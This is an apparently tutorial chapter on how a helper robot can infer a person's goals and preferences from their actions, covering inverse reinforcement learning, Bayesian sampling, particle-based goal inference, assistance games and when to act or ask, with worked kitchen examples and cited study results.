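Suppose a cook made soup on eight of the last ten evenings and salad on the other two, and the only feature is whether the dish is warm. The observed count is 0.8 warm dishes per evening. With a weight of 0, both dishes are equally likely and the expected count is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight should rise. At a weight of 0.3, the expected count is 0.57, which is still too low. The search stops at a weight of about 1.39, where the expected count matches the observed 0.8.

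A meal has many steps, so the expected counts take more work. With six actions at each of ten steps, there are about 60 million paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them:

1. Work backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from each state. An action's share of its state's total is the probability that the person takes it.
2. Work forwards from the start, using these probabilities to calculate how often the person would visit each state.
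3. Multiply the visits by the features of each state to get the expected counts.
4. Move the weights along the gradient, and repeat until the observed and expected counts match.

In a kitchen with 100 states, each pass takes about 6,000 small calculations. The algorithm runs both passes each time it changes the weights, but it follows the gradient to a good set of weights instead of trying ten million sets.

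Ziebart and colleagues used it on recordings of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared an average of 79 per cent of its distance with the real one. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72 per cent, and the best version of a model that applied the Boltzmann rule to each turn gave 78 per cent. The improvement over this last model was statistically significant but small.

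The two models can still disagree. Suppose a cook can get out a bowl, which leads to one salad, or a pot, which leads to onion soup or leek soup, and all three meals are equally good. The Boltzmann rule gives the bowl and the pot a probability of one half each, so each soup gets a quarter. The path model gives each meal a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider this an advantage, because equally good plans get equal probabilities and better plans always get higher ones. But it also makes soup more probable because the model's builder listed more ways to make it. If the two soups differed only in which side of the counter the cook walked round, most people would say the extra path shouldn't count.

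Once it has the weights, the robot can use them to infer today's goal from an unfinished path. For a driver who has travelled from A to B:

P(destination | path so far) ∝ P(destination) × (sum of exp(reward) over routes from B) / (sum of exp(reward) over routes from A)

Both sums cover routes to that destination. Their ratio is high if the driver has made good progress towards it and low if the driver has moved away from it. A kitchen robot can likewise use months of records to learn how much a cook minds extra walking, and then work out from that which dish the cook is making now.

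The recordings should come from people who want similar things. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, which is reasonable if taxi drivers mostly agree about roads. But if one cook always makes soup and another always makes salad, the fitted weight on warmth is zero, which describes neither cook. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) instead sorts the recordings into groups with different rewards, without fixing the number of groups in advance.

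### What one best estimate leaves out

Suppose the robot has seen the cook make only one dinner, a soup. No finite weight on warmth fits this perfectly, because a higher weight always makes soup more probable. Ziebart and colleagues' fitting method in effect penalises large weights, which keeps the estimate from growing without limit. The robot still gets a single number that doesn't show how little evidence supports it.

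A posterior does show this. Suppose the weight can take five values, all equally probable beforehand.

| Weight on warmth | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of soup at this weight | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Posterior after one soup | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The most probable weight is 2, and a robot using only this estimate would expect soup tomorrow with a probability of 0.88. Averaging over all five weights gives 0.66. The single estimate also leaves out the probability of about 0.16 that the cook prefers cold dishes. The two forecasts would nearly agree after a hundred dinners, but a robot working with a new cook has to help during the first few.

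*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior, if the person's strategy is optimal and completely known. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) showed that most of the earlier algorithms can be interpreted in the same way.

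Planning for the most probable candidate can also lead a robot to give less useful help. Suppose the robot gives onion soup a probability of 0.4, and green salad and Greek salad 0.3 each. If it plans for soup, it puts the water on, which has a 0.4 chance of being useful. Getting out the salad bowl has a 0.6 chance, because both salads need it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot choosing one strategy to follow throughout does best, on average, to plan with the mean of the posterior rewards. If useful help is worth 1 and useless help 0, the mean rewards equal these chances, so the robot gets out the bowl. The mean doesn't show how much the candidates differ, which a robot needs to know when it could wait or ask.

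The same loss of information can be dangerous on the road. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that has just entered an intersection and might go straight or turn left across the robot's path. A method that returns only the best-fitting goal may predict with high confidence that the car will go straight. An experienced driver would wait until the other driver had committed to going straight or turning.

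### Sampling reward functions

The robot can compute the whole posterior when there are five possible weights, but not when every state has its own reward, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it instead. The input is a list of states and the actions the person took in them, together with a prior, a model of the environment and a value for β. The output is a large collection of reward functions, in which more probable ones appear more often. If 700 of 1,000 samples rank soup above salad, the probability that the cook prefers soup is about 0.7.

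Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through the possible reward functions in small steps. It starts from a random one and works out the best strategy for it. It then proposes a small change, such as making a finished salad worth slightly more. If the change makes the reward function more probable given the evidence, the sampler accepts it. If the new reward function is half as probable, the sampler accepts it half the time. This calculation needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the sampler doesn't have to add up the scores of every possible reward function.

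A small change in the rewards usually doesn't change the best strategy. PolicyWalk therefore keeps the current strategy and checks whether some other action has become better. If one has, a few steps of planning from the old strategy are normally enough to update it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior and small enough rewards, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so a kitchen with twice as many states needs about four times as many samples.

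They also suggest matching the prior to the task. In a kitchen, most states are worth little in themselves and a few, such as having a finished dish, are worth a lot. A prior that puts most of its probability near the top and bottom of the reward range suits this better than one that favors middling rewards for every state. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the sampler with a uniform prior recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, even though the simulated people planned only a few steps ahead or hadn't finished learning the task.

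The repeated planning is still a heavy burden in large problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids most of it by sampling the values of actions instead of the rewards. Getting from rewards to values requires planning, but going the other way takes one subtraction:

reward of an action = its value − γ × the value of the best next action

For example, suppose fetching an onion has a value of 2, the best next action is chopping it, which has a value of 3, and γ is 0.9. The reward for fetching the onion is 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7, so the cook mildly dislikes the trip itself. The sampler can check each proposed set of values directly against the cook's actions and use the implied rewards to apply the prior. It still has to draw many samples, which becomes slow when there are many values.

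### Following partial plans

A robot can also save computation by assuming that people don't plan everything in advance. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out the partial plan they have found, and then plans again. A robot that uses this model only has to plan as far ahead as the person does.

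The Sequential Inverse Plan Search algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses called particles. Each particle contains a goal, such as making soup, and a partial plan, such as getting the pot and then the onions. When the person acts, the algorithm raises the weight of particles that predicted the result and lowers the weight of the others. It calls the planner only for particles whose plans have run out or don't cover the current situation. The probability that the person's goal is soup is the soup particles' share of the total weight.

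Particles can miss an unusual goal. If a robot draws 20 particles from the prior and omelette has a prior probability of 0.01, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them has omelette as its goal. The algorithm replaces unlikely particles with copies of more likely ones, which can also eliminate a goal too early. To counter this, it sometimes brings back a goal that the person now seems close to reaching, or revises a plan from about the point where it diverged from the person's actions.

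Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with Bayesian inference that plans fully for every goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and its average time per step.

| Task | Goals | Approximate number of states | Particles | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
| Fetching a gem through locked doors | 3 | 100,000 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s |
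| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 100,000 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

In the gem and server tasks, full planning did no better than guessing because the researchers stopped it before it had finished. When they supplied the states the person would visit, so that it could plan mainly for those, it scored 80 per cent and 100 per cent respectively. It had therefore failed because there was too much to plan. In the tiny taxi task, full planning was both faster and more accurate by this stage.

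Most of the behaviour came from simulated agents, many of which planned exactly as the particle method assumed. With recordings of five people, the method still ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem task and 73 per cent in the block task.

Modelling partial plans also helps when someone makes a mistake. In one recording, an agent whose goal was a blue gem used its only key on the nearest door and got stuck, but the particle method still identified this goal. In another, an agent turned back to collect a key it had forgotten. The particle method and human observers then revised their estimates of its goal, but the Boltzmann model kept favouring the wrong gem because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly ordinary slip. Similarly, a cook who goes back to the cupboard for stock has probably forgotten it, and a robot that infers this can fetch the stock next time.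 Across ten recordings, the particle method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

All these tasks had a fixed list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead writes candidate goals as Python programs, which can specify the order of the steps or how far apart to put things, so the robot doesn't need a complete list.

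### Training a network to give the answer

If the robot has to answer within milliseconds, it can do most of the computation beforehand. A neural network can learn from many examples to map observed behaviour directly to a posterior over the person's preferences, so the robot does no planning while the person is acting.

Jain and colleagues train such a network on recordings of drivers at an intersection, without labels for where each driver wanted to go. One half of the network takes a car's recent movements and, if available, a camera image, and proposes possible goals. During training, a planner computes how drivers with those goals would move, and the network learns to propose goals for which the planned movements match the recording. On the road, the robot needs only the half that proposes goals, and can draw a large set of them in real time. By contrast, a particle method that models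 how two drivers respond to each other has to solve many planning problems while they are driving.

In simulations, this network inferred goals more accurately than best-fit methods and made driving safer without making it less efficient. The image helped most when a car had just appeared and had shown little movement. However, the simulated drivers planned the way the network's own planner assumed, so the experiments don't show how well it would work with people who plan differently.

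A network can also produce a posterior that looks reasonable but is badly wrong. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this in 100 random grids small enough to compute a reliable posterior by sampling. From five short demonstrations, each method produced a range for every reward that should have contained the true value 90 per cent of the time. The ranges from AVRIL, an earlier neural method, contained it only 52 per cent of the time. AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the action values and fits the rewards around it, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about what the person would do.

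Their own network outputs an average and a spread for the value of each action, and estimates which values tend to rise and fall together. It then calculates the rewards with the same subtraction as the 2024 sampler. Its 90 per cent ranges contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, about as often as the sampler's. On a scale where acting at random scores 0 and acting perfectly scores 100, a robot using the network's average rewards scored 71, compared with 75 for the sampler and −22 for AVRIL.

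The new network also learned to play two Atari games from demonstrations recorded as raw images, which Bayesian methods hadn't been able to do before. Bajgar and colleagues couldn't check its posterior against sampling on these games, because sampling is too slow for problems that large. So a builder who plans to use a network in a full kitchen should first test it on a kitchen small enough that they can compute the exact posterior.

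### Separate variables for beliefs and desires

If a robot only has a prediction of where someone is going, it can't determine whether they chose the place because they like it or because they think their favourite is closed. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network that estimates desires and beliefs separately. It estimates a person's desires from ten past walks, and compares those with five recent walks to estimate which places the person believes are open. It then predicts the current destination, which stands for the person's intention, from only these two estimates and the path so far.

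The walkers were simulated, so their true desires and beliefs were available for training. Each chose among 24 places, such as cafés and gyms, and wrongly believed that up to five of them were closed. Doering and colleagues compared the structured network with three others. The first received only the current path, the second also received the past walks, and the third learned to estimate beliefs and desires but didn't have to use those estimates to predict the destination. They also tested a Bayesian inverse planner that had a good model of how the walkers chose their routes. The table shows how often each method's top prediction was correct.

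| Method | Familiar walkers, halfway | New walkers, halfway | Familiar walkers, 90% of the way | New walkers, 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current path only | 28% | 26% | 51% | 51% |
| Current path and past walks | 32% | 29% | 47% | 45% |
| Also learns beliefs and desires, but can bypass them | 32% | 28% | 49% | 46% |
| Must predict through beliefs and desires | 36% | 36% | 59% | 60% |
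| Bayesian inverse planner | 35% | 40% | 68% | 71% |

The structured network did as well with new walkers as with familiar ones, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised individuals. Its lead over the network that saw past walks was statistically significant only late in the journey and depended on the training runs. In a separate check with five random starting points, the network that could bypass beliefs and desires was right 25 per cent of the time and the structured network 20 per cent. When the walkers had many more false beliefs, both scored about 30 per cent. The evidence doesn't show that separate variables reliably make predictions more accurate.

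Most of the improvement from using separate variables came from desires. Removing them made predictions much worse, while removing beliefs changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network was also poor at detecting false beliefs. It correctly judged whether a walker thought a place was open about 76 per cent of the time, but always answering "open" would have been correct about 86 per cent of the time, because false beliefs were rare.

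The main advantage of separate variables is that a robot can change one and see how its predictions change. When Doering and colleagues replaced a walker's estimated desires with those typical of someone looking for food, for example, the probability of going to a place of that type rose by about 15 percentage points. Marking the walker's actual destination as closed lowered the probability of going there by only about two points. A kitchen robot could predict in the same way what a cook would do after learning that there was no lettuce, but it shouldn't yet rely on the prediction because these effects are so small.

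This kind of training currently depends on simulation because real people's desires and beliefs are not labeled. The Bayesian planner needed no such labels and usually predicted better, but it had the advantage of a route model that suited the walkers.

### Choosing a method

| Candidates | Data | Time to answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short list, in a small kitchen | A few actions | Immediate, if the plans are ready | Exact update after each action |
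| A short list, with too many states to plan for | A few actions | A second to half a minute per action | Particles with partial plans |
| Many possible weights | Many recordings of similar people | Minutes or hours | Maximum-entropy IRL |
| Unknown rewards in a small kitchen | A few recordings | Minutes or hours | Sampling from the posterior |
| Many unknown rewards, or camera images | Many recordings or a good simulator for training | Milliseconds, after long training | A neural network that outputs a posterior |

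The times depend on the computer and the task, but the order of the methods from fastest to slowest should stay the same. Most kitchen robots should start with the exact update, since it is easy to check and cooks rarely choose among more than a few dozen dishes on a given evening. The robot can combine it with a slower method that runs overnight, estimating how much the cook dislikes walking and using that estimate to plan each likely dish. In the morning, the robot only has to multiply, unless ingredients have been moved and it has to plan again.

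## Inferring preferences when the person reacts to the AI

After a week with the robot, a cook who wants soup may stop getting out the pot because the robot always does it. A robot that still models the cook as working alone will wrongly treat the missing pot as evidence against soup. Suppose a cook working alone gets the pot out within five minutes nine times in ten when making soup, and one time in ten when making salad. Under that model, five minutes without a pot lowers the probability of soup from 0.5 to 0.1. But if a soup cook who expects help leaves the pot in the cupboard nine times in ten, as a salad cook does, the missing pot isn't evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 0.5.

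Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this mistake because it assumes that people act as if nobody else were there. The remedy is a human model that takes the robot into account:

P(action | preference, situation, what the person expects the robot to do)

In *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024), a robot arm uses a model of this kind to help someone move a clothes hanger between three hanging points. The robot keeps separate reward functions for the person and itself. When estimating the person's, it assumes the person expects it to follow its current strategy. It also ignores any stretch in which the hanger went back and forth, since the person may just have been correcting the robot.

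Twenty-four people compared this robot with one that copied their last trip from the same starting point. They found the task easier with the learning robot and felt it better understood where they wanted to go, but they did not report significantly less effort, and the arm recorded no drop in the force they used. The copying robot did better on only one of the nine trips, the one that repeated the previous trip from that point. Copying has a more basic limit in a team because, as *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) points out, the two partners may need to do entirely different tasks.

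### Assistance games

People may also change what they do in order to show the robot what they want. The usual way to describe this mathematically is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced under the name in their title. It has two players, a person and a robot, who share one reward function:

R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

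The parameter θ describes what the person wants. At the start, only the person knows θ, but both the person and the AI know how probable each value is. At every step, they both see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Each tries to maximize the total reward.

The robot tries to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopting them as its own. If someone wants coffee every morning, the robot's goal should be for that person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. Sharing a reward gives the person an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

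Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that a person's best choice can differ from what an expert would do alone. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

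A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. An expert with this preference, working alone, would make two staples. A robot that expects the person to act like this expert would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, use the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| The person makes | Value of these | The robot makes | Value of these | Total |
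|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1 from the robot's better choice. The same holds for anyone whose θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Even if the robot accounts for this, its best response when the person makes one of each is still to make 50 of each, so neither player has a reason to change.

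Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people showing a robot around a grid, using 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who planned for the robot's benefit visited other good spots too, and the robot then made better choices. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used a faster method to solve larger games and found that the person teaches the robot in those solutions as well.

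The robot can still work from a posterior over the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies for the person and the robot depends only on the current state and that posterior. But "optimal" here means the best the two could do if they agreed on their strategies beforehand, and a cook and a new robot have made no such agreement.

### A block that fits both shapes

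In some assistance games, a robot that expects the person to act as they would alone leaves them no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. They have already stacked two blocks. The low shape needs two more, both at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

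Let b be the probability the robot gives to the low shape before the person moves. The person wants the low shape and puts a block at the side. Someone working alone on the low shape would always do this, but someone working alone on the tall shape would do it half the time, since the order of the last two blocks doesn't matter. Bayes' rule gives:

P(low | side) = b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

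If b is 0.2, the probability of the low shape rises only to 0.33, so the robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability and puts the last block on top. If the person placed a block on top instead, the robot would be certain of the tall shape and complete it with a block at the side. Whenever b starts below one third, the person cannot use this block to get the low shape built. Modeling the person as more rational doesn't help, because the formula is already for a person who never makes mistakes.

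### Reasoning about each other

The solution is for each player to consider how the other is reasoning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe four levels of reasoning, using H for the human and R for the robot.

| Level | What it does |
|---|---|
| H0 | Builds as if alone |
| R1 | Assumes the person is H0, updates its probabilities and responds |
| H2 | Predicts how R1 would respond to each action, and chooses with that in mind |
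| R3 | Assumes the person is H2, updates its probabilities and responds |

A *pedagogic* person (H2) acts partly to show what they want. A *pragmatic* robot (R3) interprets the person's actions as meant to show what they want. A *literal* robot (R1) is the standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) robot.

H2 imagines an R1 that usually picks the better response but sometimes errs, following the Boltzmann rule. With b at 0.2 and R1's rationality parameter at 1, R1 answers a block at the side with another at the side 34 per cent of the time. It answers a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. H2 can therefore expect these scores:

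| H2 places the block | If H2 wants the low shape | If H2 wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape does better to put a block on top, because that removes R1's doubt. Only someone who wants the low shape has a reason to put it at the side. If H2 reliably picks the better action, R3 can be certain of the low shape as soon as it sees a block at the side, however low a probability it had assigned to that shape before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot *corrigible*, meaning that the person can still steer it to the right goal.

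The inference is strong only if H2 chooses very reliably. If H2's own β is 1, a block at the side raises R3's probability of the low shape only from 0.20 to 0.31, and even a β of 5 raises it only to 0.71. The inference also depends on how reliable H2 thinks R1 is. If H2 imagines an R1 with a β of 10, which hardly ever errs, the two placements differ by only about 0.003 points for either shape, and H2's β would have to be above 500 before R3 considered the low shape more likely. If H2 imagined an R1 that never erred, the placements would be worth exactly the same, and R3 would learn nothing from H2's choice. A builder can avoid this by giving the imagined R1 a moderate β, but real people would still have to act as if they had imagined the same robot.

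Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if both players are fully rational and two conditions hold, H2 and R3 are a best pair for the whole game, so one round of this reasoning is enough. First, every goal needs a best action for H2 that isn't also best for another goal. A cook with six possible first moves therefore can't distinguish seven dishes in one step. Second, after the signal, the team must still be able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal all along. A soup cook who needs both a knife and an onion can signal by fetching the onion first without losing anything, but the person who made one paperclip and one staple had to give something up to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm checks both conditions before relying on the signal.

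### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching it, can badly misjudge the preferences of someone who is just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. A person who doesn't mind the grass takes the pavement half the time if they aren't teaching, but always walks on the grass if they are, to show that it's allowed. When a person takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes they aren't teaching, lowers its probability that grass is allowed from 0.5 to 0.33, but a pragmatic robot lowers it to 0.

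Milli and Dragan prove that this mismatch is never less costly than the opposite one, in any game where both players get the same reward. The proof compares four pairs, from best to worst:

1. A pragmatic robot with a teaching person.
2. A literal robot with a teaching person.
3. A literal robot with a person who isn't teaching.
4. A pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching.

A person who teaches does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching person. With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because by assumption teaching doesn't make things worse with that robot. A person who doesn't teach does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching.

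The block example follows this order. Suppose one person in five wants the low shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes slips. The team then completes the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| The person builds as if alone (H0) | 80% | 60% |
| The person signals (H2) | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot fails with people who want the tall shape and happen to place the side block first. It does better on average only if more than half the people signal.

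Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on recordings of 60 people crossing grids with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants were only trying to score. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and that they would get a bonus for that learner's points. As the theory predicted, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one at inferring which colours lost points, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

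One reason is that people teach inconsistently. Only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the literal model. In simulations, this mixture cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, but it was still more accurate than the literal robot. People must therefore have departed from the teaching model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a human model that predicted the teachers' actions much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve.

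A model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring preferences. A kitchen version of Milli and Dragan's example has nine cooks. Of the three who want soup, two fetch an onion first and one fetches a knife. Of the six who want salad, four fetch a lettuce first and two fetch a knife. Model A assumes that every cook fetches the distinctive ingredient two times in three and the knife otherwise. Model B makes the same assumption about soup cooks but assumes that salad cooks fetch the knife two times in three. Model A assigns the nine first moves four times the probability that Model B does. Both models identify the dish from an onion or a lettuce. After a knife, Model A gives soup and salad equal probability, while Model B gives salad two thirds, which is the actual proportion among the cooks who fetch a knife.

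Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block example, the 80 per cent of people who succeed with the literal robot all wanted the tall shape. Everyone who wanted the low shape failed and could have done nothing about it. With the pragmatic robot, anyone who knows what the two placements mean can get either shape.

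This is a good argument for a robot that people use every day and can learn to steer, but it is weaker for first meetings. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also computed their example without testing it on people, whereas Milli and Dragan's data came from real people trying to teach. A builder should probably start with a literal robot, and switch to a pragmatic one only after telling cooks how it will interpret their actions and checking that they do act to signal their preferences. In cases like the block example, where a literal robot would leave someone powerless, the builder needs to give people another way to correct it.

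### Teammates who are still learning about each other

In a new team, people may not know each other's preferences either. When two cooks share a kitchen for the first time, one may start a soup, then stop when they see that the other is already making one. An observer who assumes that both knew the plan from the start may conclude that the cook who stopped dislikes making soup.

Most earlier methods for inferring the rewards of several agents at once assume that teammates know each other's rewards. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, dropped this assumption. Their method starts with a list of typical reward functions, called profiles. It applies Bayes' rule to a recording of the team to infer what each member could have believed about the other at every step. It then fits each member's reward weights by maximum-entropy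 IRL, simulating the teammate according to those changing beliefs. For example, the method can explain why a cook abandoned a soup by inferring that the cook didn't yet know what the other cook was making.

They tested the method on a simulated rescue team of a medic and an explorer, who had to evacuate each victim together. The results depended heavily on the choice of profiles. When the method assumed that each agent believed the other wanted the opposite of what it did want, the fitted weights did not converge. When the profiles included only random, purely task-focused and purely helpful behaviour, agents using the fitted weights behaved much like the original agents, even though none of the profiles was correct.

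The estimated weights were less reliable. The explorer's true weight on going to the medic's aid was 0.25, but the method estimated 0.01, 0.62 or 0.26, depending on the profiles. The version that knew the medic's exact rewards produced the 0.01 estimate. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the method has found what a teammate wants. Wu and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on people.

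An AI that joins such a team has to adapt to its partner while still inferring the partner's preferences. Before the AI meets its partner, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, build a library of recorded behaviour from agents whose rewards they know, and train the AI to play well for any reward function it is given. When the AI meets a new partner, it compares the partner's actions with the library, and treats a reward function as more probable if agents with similar rewards acted like the partner. It then plays for the average of the probable reward functions, without having to plan or retrain.

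In a battle from the video game StarCraft, this AI earned more reward with nine of eleven unfamiliar partners than any of the eight alternatives did. Its average reward was 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best alternative, which always played aggressively. In another game, its partners changed their aims every 20 rounds, and it adjusted within five to ten rounds each time. All the partners were programs. In StarCraft, their possible aims were mixtures of only two things, keeping their own side alive and damaging the enemy, whereas a library for a kitchen would have to cover far more.

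Teammates who agree on the dish still have to divide the work. *Too many cooks*, a 2021 paper by Sarah Wu, Rose Wang and colleagues, introduced a method for this called Bayesian Delegation. The method splits the delivery of a dish in Overcooked into subtasks, such as picking up an ingredient or putting it in the pot (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024, *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*). Each player infers which subtask the others are doing and chooses its own accordingly. For example, if the cook walks towards the onions, the robot can fetch a plate.

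### What people infer about the AI

Dividing work like this goes more smoothly if the cook can also tell what the robot is doing. Yu and colleagues tested how well people infer an agent's goal from its movements. They showed 200 people recordings of an agent moving through a small grid and asked which of two destinations it was heading for. People were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model in which people expect the agent to take the shortest route matched their answers only half the time. A model in which people expect ordinary, imperfect movement matched 58 per cent of their answers, slightly fewer than predicting that people would always name the true goal.

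These people were only watching, and someone working with a robot every day might do better. Even so, the result is a reason not to give a robot a human model like H2, which assumes that people can predict the robot's response precisely. It also suggests that the robot should make its goals easier for people to infer. Yu and colleagues trained an agent that received extra reward when a model of human beliefs could infer its goal from its moves, and people identified its goal significantly more often.

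Four hundred people then played a game in which the person and the AI scored only by reaching the same kind of goal, a star or a triangle, without communicating. The AI that took people's beliefs into account scored significantly higher than four others, including one trained with a model of people's behaviour alone. In one layout it moved upwards, which showed that it was heading for the star, and 10 of 12 people joined it there. An AI trained by self-play moved downwards, which didn't show which goal it was heading for, and only 5 of 13 people reached the same kind of goal as it did.

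The extra modelling can also do harm. When the simulated partner ignored the AI's goal, the belief-aware AI scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the AI that modelled only behaviour. When the partner did try to read the AI's goal, the belief-aware AI did better, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.66.

A robot must also account for its own influence on the cook when it interprets the cook's next action. Suppose the robot guesses salad and gets out the bowl, and the cook then fetches a lettuce. Under the first human model in the kitchen example, the lettuce would raise the probability of salad from 0.5 to 0.86. But a cook who wanted soup may see the bowl and decide to go along with the robot. If a soup cook would now fetch the lettuce half the time and a salad cook eight times in ten, the probability should rise only to 0.62. A robot that ignores its influence will be too confident in its guess because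 it treats the cook's cooperation as a sign that the cook wanted salad all along.

### Partners who gain by misleading the robot

In an assistance game with one person, the person has nothing to gain by misleading the robot, because the robot tries to maximise that person's reward. This changes when the robot also has to consider somebody else. In the earlier example, the team lost 3 when the cook did the chopping instead of the robot, so the robot should let the cook chop only if the cook values chopping at more than 3. A cook who values it at 2 can grab the knife every time, as if it were worth 4. If the robot lets them chop, the cook gains 2 and the team loses 3. A pragmatic robot may be especially easy to fool, since it assumes that the cook is trying to inform it.

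Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare assistance games with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for employees who have their own desires. They argue that a robot needs no such incentives, because the only problem is that it lacks information about what the person wants. But a robot may serve several people with competing aims. For that case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest something like mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by revealing their true preferences.

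A simple rule of this kind would require a cook who insists on chopping to also take over another of the robot's chores, one the cook values avoiding at 3. A cook who values chopping at 2 would then lose 1 by insisting, and one who values it at 4 would gain 1. The robot doesn't have to judge how sincerely the cook grabs the knife, but it needs to know how much the cook wants to avoid the chore, and the cook may have a reason to exaggerate that too.

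## Acting on an uncertain estimate

Suppose the robot has to choose between fetching a soup bowl and a salad bowl. Fetching the right bowl has a value of 1, and fetching the wrong one has a value of −2, because it gets in the way and someone has to clear it up. Waiting has a value of 0. Asking the cook has a value of −0.2 because it interrupts them, but the robot then knows which bowl to fetch, so asking and then fetching the right bowl has a total value of 0.8.

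If p is the probability of the more likely dish, fetching the bowl for that dish is worth, on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

This is more than 0.8 only when p is above 0.93. With β = 1 and even odds at the start, the robot should therefore ask after one onion and act after two.

| The cook has fetched | Probability of soup | Value of fetching the soup bowl | Value of asking | Better choice |
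|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.80 | Ask |
| one onion | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 | Ask |
| two onions | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 | Fetch the bowl |

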